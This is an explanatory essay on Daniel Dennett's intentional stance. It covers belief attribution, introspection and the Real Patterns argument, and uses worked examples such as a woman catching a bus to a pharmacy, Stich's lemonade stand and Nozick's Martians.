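# Dennett's intentional stance and whether the experience of reasoning reveals how thinking works

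## Beliefs, concepts and what a report of reasoning can be right about

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named this method and built a theory of mind on it. He held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the method reliably predicts. People also describe themselves in terms of beliefs and desires. When they reason, it seems to them that they are handling concepts, premises and conclusions. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether that experience reveals how thinking works.

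People routinely explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires. They say that a man went back into the house because he thought he had left the gas on, or that a woman is being nice to her uncle because she wants to borrow his car. As Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers*, this method works with people almost all the time, and it takes so little effort that they easily overlook how much they depend on it.

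### A woman takes the bus

Suppose a woman wants to collect a prescription. She thinks that the pharmacy shuts at six, that it is twenty to six, and that walking there takes half an hour. A neighbour who knows all this predicts that she will take the bus, and she does. On the bus, a friend asks why she didn't walk, and she explains that she would have got there at ten past six. Something also happened in her brain between when she looked at the clock and when she got on the bus.

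That gives three descriptions: the neighbour's, her own, and one that a neuroscientist might someday write. The neighbour's prediction assumed only that she would do what made sense given what she knew and wanted. Her own explanation might have come from the same kind of working out, applied to herself a minute after the event. All three may still describe the same sequence of inner events, in which three beliefs and a conclusion occurred in her one after another. In that case, the neighbour guessed the sequence, she observed it, and a good enough scanner would have recorded it.

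In philosophical usage, a belief is the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. It requires neither reflection nor doubt, so the woman believes that she has a head even if she has never thought about it. Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something a sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. The woman believes that the pharmacy shuts at six, and an assistant behind the counter hopes that it does, so they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

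Predicting what she will do from her three beliefs also requires a desire, since a person with the same beliefs and no prescription to collect would stay at home. It also requires beliefs that nobody mentioned, such as that the bus will get there in under twenty minutes and that a closed pharmacy won't serve her. She may never have put either thought to herself in words. Many philosophers hold that a belief is, in central cases, a representation in the head that carries the belief's content and plays the right role in thought and action. Others take the pattern of what a person does and would do to be fundamental, and their view easily accounts for unspoken beliefs like these.

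A concept is a part of a thought that can recur in other thoughts. For example, the concept BUS, which philosophers write in capitals, occurs in both "the bus is late" and "I'll take the bus". What concepts are is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, which the brain or mind combines into larger ones. A second view identifies concepts with abilities, so having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. On the third view, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a version of this view, adds that the same concept may have different mental representations in different people. So when the woman says that she was thinking about the bus, whether she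 implies anything about an item in her head depends on one's theory of concepts.

Introspection, in a broad sense, is whatever process lets people report their own current mental states without observing their own outward behaviour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out, we find out whether someone else is happy by looking at how they behave, but we typically don't have to do this to know whether we are happy ourselves. The woman would not be introspecting if she noticed that she was sitting on a bus and concluded that she must have been short of time. Nor would she be if the friend asked her a week later, because she would then have to rely on memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers roughly agree that introspection yields judgments only about one's own current or very recent mental states. They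 disagree about whether it must detect a state that already existed. Some self-knowledge may work differently, with the person making up her mind as she says what she thinks.

### Persons, parts, contents and vehicles

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), his first book, Dennett distinguished two levels at which one can explain what people do. Personal-level statements are about the woman as a whole, for example that she read the clock, worked out that she would be late and decided on the bus. Subpersonal statements are about the parts and processes that make her work. Psychologists began producing many of these in the 1950s and 1960s, when they started to model the brain on the computer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with the well-known model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974. The model divides a capacity such as mental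 arithmetic among components. One stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a central executive coordinates them. On this account, the woman adds thirty minutes to twenty to six, while one of the components keeps the sound of "twenty to six" available to her.

Critics objected that only people calculate, judge and remember. They argued that saying part of a brain does so is like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. They also foresaw a regress, because if a calculator in the head explains a person's calculating, another calculator must explain that one. Dennett answered that some brain processes are enough like guessing or deciding to justify extending those words to them. He added that the regress stops if we explain each agent as a team of less clever ones, and continue until their jobs are so simple that we don't need psychological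 words to describe them.

This defends subpersonal psychology without settling how its statements relate to personal ones. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), Zoe Drayson reads Dennett as distinguishing two kinds of explanation and leaving their relation open. In *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), Dänzer applies the distinction primarily to descriptive statements and only derivatively to explanations. On either reading, there may be one set of events in the woman that can be described in both personal and subpersonal terms, and it would be a mistake to imagine two separate sets.

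Philosophers use the name "interface problem" for the question of how the descriptions connect, and they have proposed different solutions. One is that the woman's capacity to reason breaks down into simpler capacities, as working memory does in the model. Another is that each step of her reasoning has a counterpart in a sequence of operations on inner symbols. A third is that her reasoning is a large-scale pattern in the activity of her nerve cells, with no layer of symbols in between. John McDowell and others of the "Pittsburgh school" doubt that science could supply the connection, because giving a person's reasons shows that it made sense for her to act as she did, and in their view no account of mechanisms does that.

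A second distinction is between the vehicle and the content of a representation. In Egan's (2013) terms, the vehicle is the physical state, which has causal powers, and the content is what that state means. The sign on the pharmacy door could be plastic letters or a painted clock face with its hands at six. Either way, its content is that the pharmacy shuts at six, and someone who knew only the content could not tell which kind of sign it was.

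The same caution applies to thoughts, whose structure may or may not reappear in the brain states that carry them. Nobody supposes that the thought that the walk takes half an hour itself takes half an hour. But the thought that the pharmacy shuts at six has parts, PHARMACY among them, and it is much easier to suppose that the brain state carrying it must have matching parts. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against assuming this without investigating the machinery. The language of thought hypothesis, on which thinking operates on inner sentence-like structures, is one answer to the question of how that machinery is structured.

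Susan Hurley placed the contents of a person's mental states at the personal level and their vehicles at the subpersonal level. This fits the woman's beliefs well enough, but vision scientists also assign contents to subpersonal states. They describe early visual processing as turning information about light intensity into information about edges and surfaces. States with such contents helped the woman read the clock, but she couldn't report any of them.

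### Four ways to be right

When the woman tells her friend how she reasoned, there are four separate things that she could be right about:

- what she thought, for instance that the pharmacy shuts at six;
- which considerations made the difference to what she did;
- the order in which the steps came;
- the form and mechanism of the processing, such as whether it used sentences, images or neither, and what operations it involved.

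She could easily be right about her thoughts and wrong about what moved her. Suppose the bus was pulling up just as she came out of the door, and she would have taken it even with an hour to spare. She did think that the pharmacy shut at six, but the thought didn't affect what she did. Asking her more carefully might not reveal this. A better test would be to tell her on another day that the pharmacy is open until eight, have the bus arrive at the same moment, and see whether she walks. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar distinction in 1977. They argued that people lack access to the causes of their attitudes and behaviour but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

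Whether her account gets the order of the steps right is a separate question. It runs from premises to conclusion because that is how one presents a case to a friend, but she may have set off for the stop at once and done the sum while she waited. Evidence about timing would help answer the question, as would something she said while she was still deciding. Experiments cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggest that people can introspect some intermediate processes, including rehearsing items in memory and moving their attention during a visual search.

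A report of reasoning that is correct in every other respect may still tell us very little about the form and mechanism of the thinking. If the woman did hear the words "half an hour" in her mind, that would be good evidence that she was talking silently to herself, but much weaker evidence that the processing which got her onto the bus operated on sentences. Dennett also observed that daily life constantly obliges people to put convictions into words that are more exact than the convictions were. The woman may have had only a sense that the pharmacy was too far to reach on foot in time, and may have come up with "half an hour" only when her friend asked. Dennett warned that someone who attends only to the resulting sentences will find it obvious that beliefs are rather like sentences stored in the head.

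A report can also be wrong about one thing and right about another. If an experiment showed that the closing time did not influence her, she might still have thought of it. And she could be completely wrong about her brain, as most people in history have been, and still know what she thought and why she took the bus.

### Ryle, Sellars and Dennett's first statement

Doubts about a privileged inner view were already central to *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea of the mind as a private theatre. He argued that people in principle find out about themselves in the same ways as they find out about others, but with different amounts of evidence. A lazy pupil is present for all of his own excuses and hears his own silent remarks, but he judges his work poorly because he is assessing himself. Ryle took much of what people call introspection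 to be ordinary memory of what they were doing a moment ago, with memory's usual faults. He also argued that words like "judgment" and "deduction", which appear in reports of reasoning, belong to the description of finished thinking. A farmer can stroll along a path only after he has made it by digging and carting gravel. Similarly, Euclid's proofs set out what he could do once he had his theorems, not how he found them. By this argument, the woman's tidy explanation could be an excellent case for taking the bus without describing how she reached her decision. Ryle did not deny that thinking involves a good deal of silent talk and mental calculation, though he never properly explained how people know about those. Dennett, who had been his student, later compared the position to knowing about money. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* (2002), he remarked that a financial genius can know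 everything worth knowing about bank balances and have no idea of the mechanisms by which banks maintain them.

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story about how such reports could begin. He imagined a community whose members can discuss public objects, behaviour and the meaning of what people say aloud, but have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, wants to explain why people act intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that inner episodes, which he models on speech, lie behind both their actions and their talk. His companions first apply the theory to one another, going by behaviour, and then to themselves. With training they learn to report their own thoughts without checking their behaviour. Sellars offered this as a myth, not as evidence about prehistory, but it shows how people could report their thoughts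 immediately using concepts that came from a theory about other people. Dennett first set out his own view in full in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and his leading example was a chess computer. The definition does not require that the computer really have beliefs. An opponent who speaks of its "information-store" instead of its beliefs will expect the same moves. By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance, including the woman on the bus, is a believer in the fullest sense.

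## How the intentional stance attributes beliefs and predicts behaviour

Dennett presented the intentional stance as one of three strategies for predicting what something will do. The other two, the physical stance and the design stance, require fewer assumptions about the thing being predicted.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of, what state it is in and what is acting on it. Chemists do this with exotic materials, and cooks do it when they foresee what will happen to a pot left on a lit burner. Quantum indeterminacy aside, the method works in principle for everything, but in practice it is often hopeless because something like a computer has far more physical variables than anyone could track.

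The design stance needs much less information. Almost anyone can glance at the outside of an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They assume that it works and will ring at the time shown on the alarm dial. For a more exact prediction, they could look at how the gears fit together and still ignore what metal the gears are made of. The same approach works for hearts and kidneys, and for shrubs, which gardeners expect to grow denser foliage after heavy pruning.

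But the design stance works only for a clock that is functioning properly. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict what it will do, and one has to return to the physical stance and work out what extreme cold does to springs and batteries. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns like this, as Dennett had noted in 1971. For example, they predict that a machine will not run because nobody has plugged it in.

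Someone taking the intentional stance needs no knowledge of the mechanism, but must assume both that the system works and that it will do the sensible thing, given its goals and information. A prediction can therefore fail because of a fault or a weakness in the design, such as a chess program's blind spot for a certain kind of attack. According to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a person's best hope of beating one was to treat it rather like an intelligent human opponent. The same person could later take the design stance to improve the program, or the physical stance to repair the computer.

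### The attribution rules

The fundamental rule of the intentional stance is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. In *True Believers*, Dennett spelled this out in enough detail to give a procedure:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Attribute to it, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available.
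3. Attribute the desires it ought to have. These start with survival, food, comfort and the avoidance of pain, and extend to whatever it believes to be good for it or to be the best means to its other ends.
4. Assume that it believes whatever follows from its beliefs and that it never contradicts itself, and lower this estimate as circumstances require.
5. Work out what such an agent would do, and predict that.

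The rule for attributing beliefs relies on the fact that people normally know about what they have been exposed to. If a man was present, awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule covers only relevant truths, because people don't form every belief they could. Anyone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but almost nobody does. Even with this restriction, the rule leads us to attribute slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, including important ones.

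The rule for truths also yields no false beliefs, and Dennett held that each false belief requires a special history. Suppose a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool. He also believes, truly, that he seems to see a snake there and that he is sitting less than a yard from the stool. Someone else may believe something false because Jones said it, Jones is pretty clever, and Jones did not intend to deceive him. Each history contains one error, perhaps a hallucination in the bar and a mistake by Jones, and the rest is sensible reasoning from true beliefs. Dennett estimated that the rule would cover more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubted that anyone could find an agreed way to count them.

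Attributing an odd or harmful desire to someone also requires a special history, and attributing a very specific one usually requires language. For example, a man would have to say that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, because nobody could tell this from his behaviour alone.

This procedure may seem circular, since which beliefs to attribute depends on which desires are attributed, and vice versa. In Dennett's example, a man standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett avoided the circle by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. The assumption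 may be wrong about this man, but it gives the predictor a starting point.

The assumption of rationality is just as hard to do without. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. We attribute to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. We can use these beliefs to predict what the mouse will do only if we assume it puts them together. Otherwise, we couldn't rule out its doing something utterly stupid. A perfectly rational mouse would also believe infinitely many other consequences of its beliefs, but only a few of them matter for predicting its next move.

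### The pharmacy and the chessboard

The neighbour in the pharmacy example can follow this procedure. The woman has just looked at the clock, has walked to the pharmacy before, and has often seen the opening hours on its door, so the neighbour assumes she knows the time, the length of the walk and the closing time. She has also passed a row of parked cars, but their number is irrelevant to anything she wants, so the neighbour attributes no belief about it to her. The woman ought to want her medicine without undue trouble or expense. If she walks, she will arrive after closing time. A taxi or the bus would get her there in time, but the taxi costs more, so the neighbour predicts that she will take the bus.

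Now suppose that the pharmacy began staying open until seven this week, and that the neighbour has heard about it but the woman hasn't. She falsely believes that it still closes at six, because it did whenever she went there and nobody has told her about the change. The neighbour should still predict that she will take the bus, even though she has plenty of time to walk.

The neighbour has no idea which seat she will choose or what she will say to the driver. Dennett acknowledged this limit. Nobody can use the intentional stance to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though we may be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. He also saw an advantage in leaving out the details, because it lets us chain predictions together. He imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB. The event would be unprecedented, but many of its consequences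 are easy to foresee. The president would confer with the cabinet and suspend the secretary, reporters would write stories, newspapers would run editorials on them, and readers would write letters about the editorials. No usable extension of physics or biology could predict that sequence.

The intentional stance is useful even when it can't predict a single action, as in chess. A player typically has a few dozen legal moves, and Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. When one move is clearly best, often because it is the least bad, the opponent can predict it. Otherwise, the opponent can rule out most of the legal moves but can only guess among the reasonable ones.

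The prediction also depends on what information the predictor thinks the computer has. A computer may choose a different move if it has information about its opponent's weaknesses, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. Dennett pointed out that the predictor may also be worse than the computer at finding the best move. This is much more common now than when he was writing, because chess programs play far better than any human.

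None of these predictions involves a theory of how the system reaches its decision. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, allowing for a few who would mishear him, be uncooperative or make a slip of the tongue. He would have made the same bet about any intelligent beings he could talk to, however they did their arithmetic. Winning it would therefore not confirm any particular account of how mathematicians multiply. Similarly, the neighbour's success is no evidence about whether the woman's brain went through three premises and a conclusion.

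### Why a lectern does not qualify

Dennett himself raised the objection that the procedure may seem to work on furniture too, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does.

Dennett answered that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and they chose the belief and desire to fit. Other attributions, such as a fear of stairs, would have fit just as well.

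Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse trained, with food as the reward, to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. The experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away, so that four steps no longer reach it. If the mouse has learned only a series of bodily movements, it should take four steps and jab its nose into the air. But if it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring some, it should take a fifth step. Dennett was confident that it would take the fifth step, and he used the case against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. Attributing a belief and a desire to the mouse predicts what it will do in a situation it has never been in, whereas attributing them to the lectern yields no comparable prediction.

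Thermostats are harder to classify. Dennett was happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, although an engineer who understands the device gains nothing by putting it that way. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his "unity condition", talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat does the same thing every time, operating a switch when the temperature reaches a certain point. The woman's belief that the pharmacy shuts at six might lead her to run for a bus, telephone the pharmacist or ask a friend to go in her place, and it is hard to see what else these have in common. Bennett's condition excludes thermostats, and it also has the advantage of not depending on how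 clever the predictor is. Dennett's test seems to depend on that, and he tried to deal with the problem by imagining Martians who could predict people by physics alone.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

People are not perfectly rational. But Dennett claimed in 1971 that when our predictions about them fail, we suppose that they missed some information or wanted something else before we question their rationality. If someone remains unpredictable, we may abandon the intentional stance, as he thought asylum attendants sometimes did with their patients.

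In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), Stephen Stich replied that having beliefs does not require being ideally rational. Suppose a boy running a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich would first assume that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Similarly, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he made an error in a hand calculation or forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. We often give such explanations, and we rely on them when deciding whom to blame. But an ideally rational agent would make no such mistakes, so the explanations would make no sense if having beliefs meant being ideally rational.

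Stich did accept that some kinds of irrationality make it hard to say what a person believes. He imagined a factory worker, Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect that he was lying or had a hidden motive. Stich concluded that we compare people with ourselves, not with an ideal. We know we miscalculate and forget, so the boy and the astronaut don't puzzle us, but we can't imagine making Otto's mistake.

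Asking what a chess computer ought to do often leads to the same prediction as asking what one would do in its place. A player who asks what the computer ought to do can only answer with the best move he can find, which is also the move he would play himself. The two methods give different predictions when he knows his own weaknesses. If he knows that he tends to overlook long diagonal attacks, he might expect another amateur to overlook one too, which he would never expect if he asked only for the best move.

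Stich also questioned Dennett's reason for expecting rationality. Dennett had argued that natural selection makes creatures' responses generally appropriate to their surroundings, so that their beliefs are mostly true. Stich pointed out that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. If a food once made an animal ill, the animal may do well to treat everything similar as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. To predict this from what the animal "ought" to believe, one would need to know a lot about its body, environment and history. The intentional stance was supposed to make predictions possible without such study.

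### No fact about what he believes

Dennett argued in *True Believers* that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. The attribution rules may not produce a clear answer in these cases, and Dennett denied that there must be a hidden belief the rules have failed to find. He compared attributing beliefs in such cases to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He still thought that when and why the rules stop producing an answer is an objective question.

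This is plausible for the boy. Suppose the drink costs ten cents, and he takes a quarter and hands back thirteen cents. He believes that a quarter is worth 25 cents, that the drink costs ten and that he has given the right change. He may not believe that 25 minus ten is thirteen, since he might say "fifteen" if asked. He also may not believe that the coins he handed over add up to fifteen, since he may not have added them up. There may be nothing he does, or would do, that settles which of these mistakes he made.

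We may also just not know enough about the boy. Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Can we interpret irrational behavior?* (2004) that attributions become indeterminate when the interpreter lacks relevant information about the system and its environment. If Stich went back every day for a week and the boy always counted aloud to "fifteen" while putting down thirteen cents, it would be clear that he was miscounting the coins. So it is worth trying to get this kind of evidence before concluding that there is no fact about what someone believes.

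By the end of that week, Stich could also predict that he would get thirteen cents the next day. This is a more serious difficulty for Dennett, because denying that there is a fact about what the boy believes doesn't explain how anyone could predict his mistake.

### Predicting mistakes

Psychologists have been predicting mistakes in reasoning since the 1960s. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, describe two of the best-known cases. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other. Most correctly turn over the A but miss the 2, which would break the rule if it had an A on the back. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate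 who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. It can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Researchers have replicated both results many times.

People's beliefs in the Linda experiment seem determinate. They rank one statement above another, and a psychologist could safely predict that the next group will do the same. Someone who assumed perfect rationality would predict the wrong ranking.

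Dennett did allow predictors to revise their estimate of someone's rationality downward. In 1971 he described how this might work, using a set *T* of transformations that lead from one belief to another. If we know that a system believes *p*, we can apply its *T* to *p* to find other things it believes. *T* would contain every valid inference if the system were perfectly rational. A real system's *T* contains fewer, but it can't be empty, or the system wouldn't have beliefs at all. If a creature followed a rule of inference on some subjects and not on others, we could replace the general rule with a separate one for each subject where the creature followed it. Psychologists found a similar pattern with Wason's task, where people do much better when the rule is about catching cheats.

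But Dennett saw no good reason to pick one set between the two extremes as the definition of believing, even for a particular group of people. He asked readers to imagine a population of poor chess players who make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. They are playing chess and breaking its rules, not playing a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. Dennett argued that to predict what such players actually do, we must stop talking about chess moves and talk about how they push pieces of wood around. Likewise, he thought that to predict people's actual errors, we must give up talk of belief and take the design stance or the physical stance.

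The first half of this argument is convincing, since a common mistake is still a mistake, but the second half is not. A chess teacher can predict that a beginner will try to castle while in check, which is illegal, and it would be very hard to express that prediction without the vocabulary of chess. It would be similarly hard to express the prediction about Linda without the vocabulary of belief, because the psychologist predicts that people who believe the description of her will come to believe something else about her.

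Dennett was right that knowledge of errors must come from something other than the theory of what people ought to think. One explanation of the Linda result is that people judge probability by how closely someone resembles a typical example, and researchers couldn't have found that out by asking what it is rational to believe. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett admitted that we predict lapses in everyday terms, as when we say that an opponent will forget about a knight once we move the queen. He called the generalisations behind such predictions "loose-jointed" and expected that, if they were rigorously supported, they would turn into predictions from the design or physical stance. In a later paper he granted that everyday prediction uses many things people have learned from experience about one another's beliefs and desires, but he still insisted that these rest on a framework of what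 people ought to believe and want.

Much of that framework is compatible with the evidence. According to Smithies and colleagues, even the more pessimistic research programmes find that people often reason well, so the experiments rule out only the view that believers must be perfectly rational. They don't rule out the view that believers must be minimally rational, which Smithies and colleagues reject on other grounds. Bortolotti, in *Agency without rationality*, adds that superstition and prejudice don't stop us from interpreting people and predicting what they will do.

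The neighbour can combine the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose the woman always forgets that the buses run less often on Saturdays. The neighbour can then predict that next Saturday she will leave home too late and find the pharmacy shut. Assuming that she is rational would not be enough to predict this. The neighbour has to know about her bad memory, as well as where she wants to go and how she thinks she will get there.

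## What makes a belief attribution true

People sometimes make correct predictions from false attributions. Suppose the neighbour thinks the woman hates walking, and so expects her to take the bus. She does take it, but only because she is short of time. She likes walking, and when she has an hour to spare she will go on foot, and the neighbour will discover the mistake.

Dennett's criterion allows for such cases because it concerns the best possible interpretation of a person, even if nobody has worked it out. In *True Believers*, Dennett held that to believe that *p* is to be an intentional system for which *p* occurs as a belief in the most predictive interpretation. So the woman believes that the pharmacy shuts at six if that belief is part of the interpretation that would best predict her behaviour over the long run.

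Dennett placed his account of belief between two views that people usually take to be the only options. The first treats having a belief like having a virus, as a fact about what is inside someone. Observers can guess at it from the outside, and a good enough brain examination would settle it. The second treats having a belief more like having style or talent, so the answer depends on what one is interested in. Dennett agreed with the first view that belief is an objective matter, but he thought one can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance works. He called this a milder sort of realism because it implies that some questions about belief have no answer, as when people deceive themselves.

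In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) conceded that the label "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake. He had also once let the philosopher Ned Block call him an instrumentalist, someone who treats theoretical entities only as tools for prediction, and then had to work hard to correct that impression.

Dennett preferred to compare beliefs to centres of gravity. A boat's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking the boat apart, but a boat with a low one is harder to capsize. Peter Smith objected to the comparison because he thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected because he thought they were real. Dennett replied by inventing another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. He suggested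 that we call centres of gravity real because they help us describe real forces, and that we should judge beliefs the same way.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for any view that ties belief to prediction. Suppose there are Martians so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. It seems that from their point of view we are not believers, and so whether we have beliefs depends on the limitations of whoever is observing us.

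Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. He could have dialled with another finger or chosen other words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Martians who don't realise this miss a pattern in the world they are observing.

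They could presumably calculate what would have followed from each of these alternatives and find that the market did the same thing every time. But they would then have an endless list of physically different events and no idea that all of them were orders for 500 shares.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's correct prediction from so little information would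 look like magic to the Martian.

Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and a desire to win. He tried to fix this by disguising the human as a Martian, and concluded that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. This is plausible, but it concerns what the Martians need. The stockbroker example is better evidence that the pattern is objective, because the different ways of placing an order would have the same effect even if nobody were interpreting anyone. The criterion therefore doesn't by itself lead to a regress of interpreters.

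### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained what he meant by calling a pattern real. He used a computer program to print six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. The program also changes some of the dots at random. In frame D it changes 1% of them, and the bars are obvious. In frame F it changes half, and nobody can see any bars.

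Suppose we want to send one of these frames to someone who can't see it. We could report, in order, whether each dot is black or white, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. Dennett called this the bit map. For frame D, we could instead describe the bars and then list the exceptions. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that can't be compressed.

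Sending just the letter "D" would be cheating, because it works only if the recipient already has a copy of the six frames. A system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

Frame D has about nine exceptions. There are roughly 10²¹ ways of choosing nine dots from 900, and it takes about 70 bits to say which of these is the right one. More generally, if a proportion *p* of the dots are exceptions, recording them takes an average of

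H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per dot. This quantity is the binary entropy. At 10% noise it is 0.469, and multiplying by 900 gives 422 bits. The results for all six frames are:

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for describing the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
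| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The bars are a real pattern if we can describe them in fewer bits than the limit in the last column. This is easy for frame D and impossible for frame F. The same program made frame F, but Dennett denied that it contains a hidden pattern, because he thought a pattern must be recognisable in principle.

How many bits a description saves also depends on finding a good code. Dennett suggested stating the rule and then listing the exceptions by number, as in "dots 57, 88". Each number takes about ten bits, so the list takes 90 bits for frame D. But frame B has about 90 exceptions, and listing them would take 900 bits, as many as the bit map. The bars in frame B are still real, because a better code can describe the exceptions in only 422 bits.

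People may also overlook a pattern because of how the data are presented, or because they lack the right knowledge. If we rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, hardly anyone would notice the pattern. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random.

When we predict what people will do, we don't usually want an exact copy of the data. The neighbour doesn't care which foot the woman puts on the bus first. Dennett allowed for this by pointing out that we can describe frame A as bars with particular exceptions, as bars with 25% noise, or simply as bars. The neighbour's description of the woman is like the last two, because it leaves out most of what she does and will sometimes be wrong.

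### A chess player made of dots

Dennett extended the argument from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and each with eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid's whole future without error, and so is in the position of Nozick's Martians.

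But people who watch the game soon start talking about "gliders", five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and "eaters" that destroy them. The cells themselves never move; only the pattern of on and off cells changes. People can still use gliders to predict what will happen, though a prediction may fail if stray debris gets in the way.

Such parts can form a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells and a screen about three kilometres across to show them all. Since such a computer could run any program, it could play chess. Someone who knew it was playing chess could try to predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of working out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett thought we save about as much effort when we predict that a person will duck if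 we throw a brick at him, rather than tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals from there to his muscles.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

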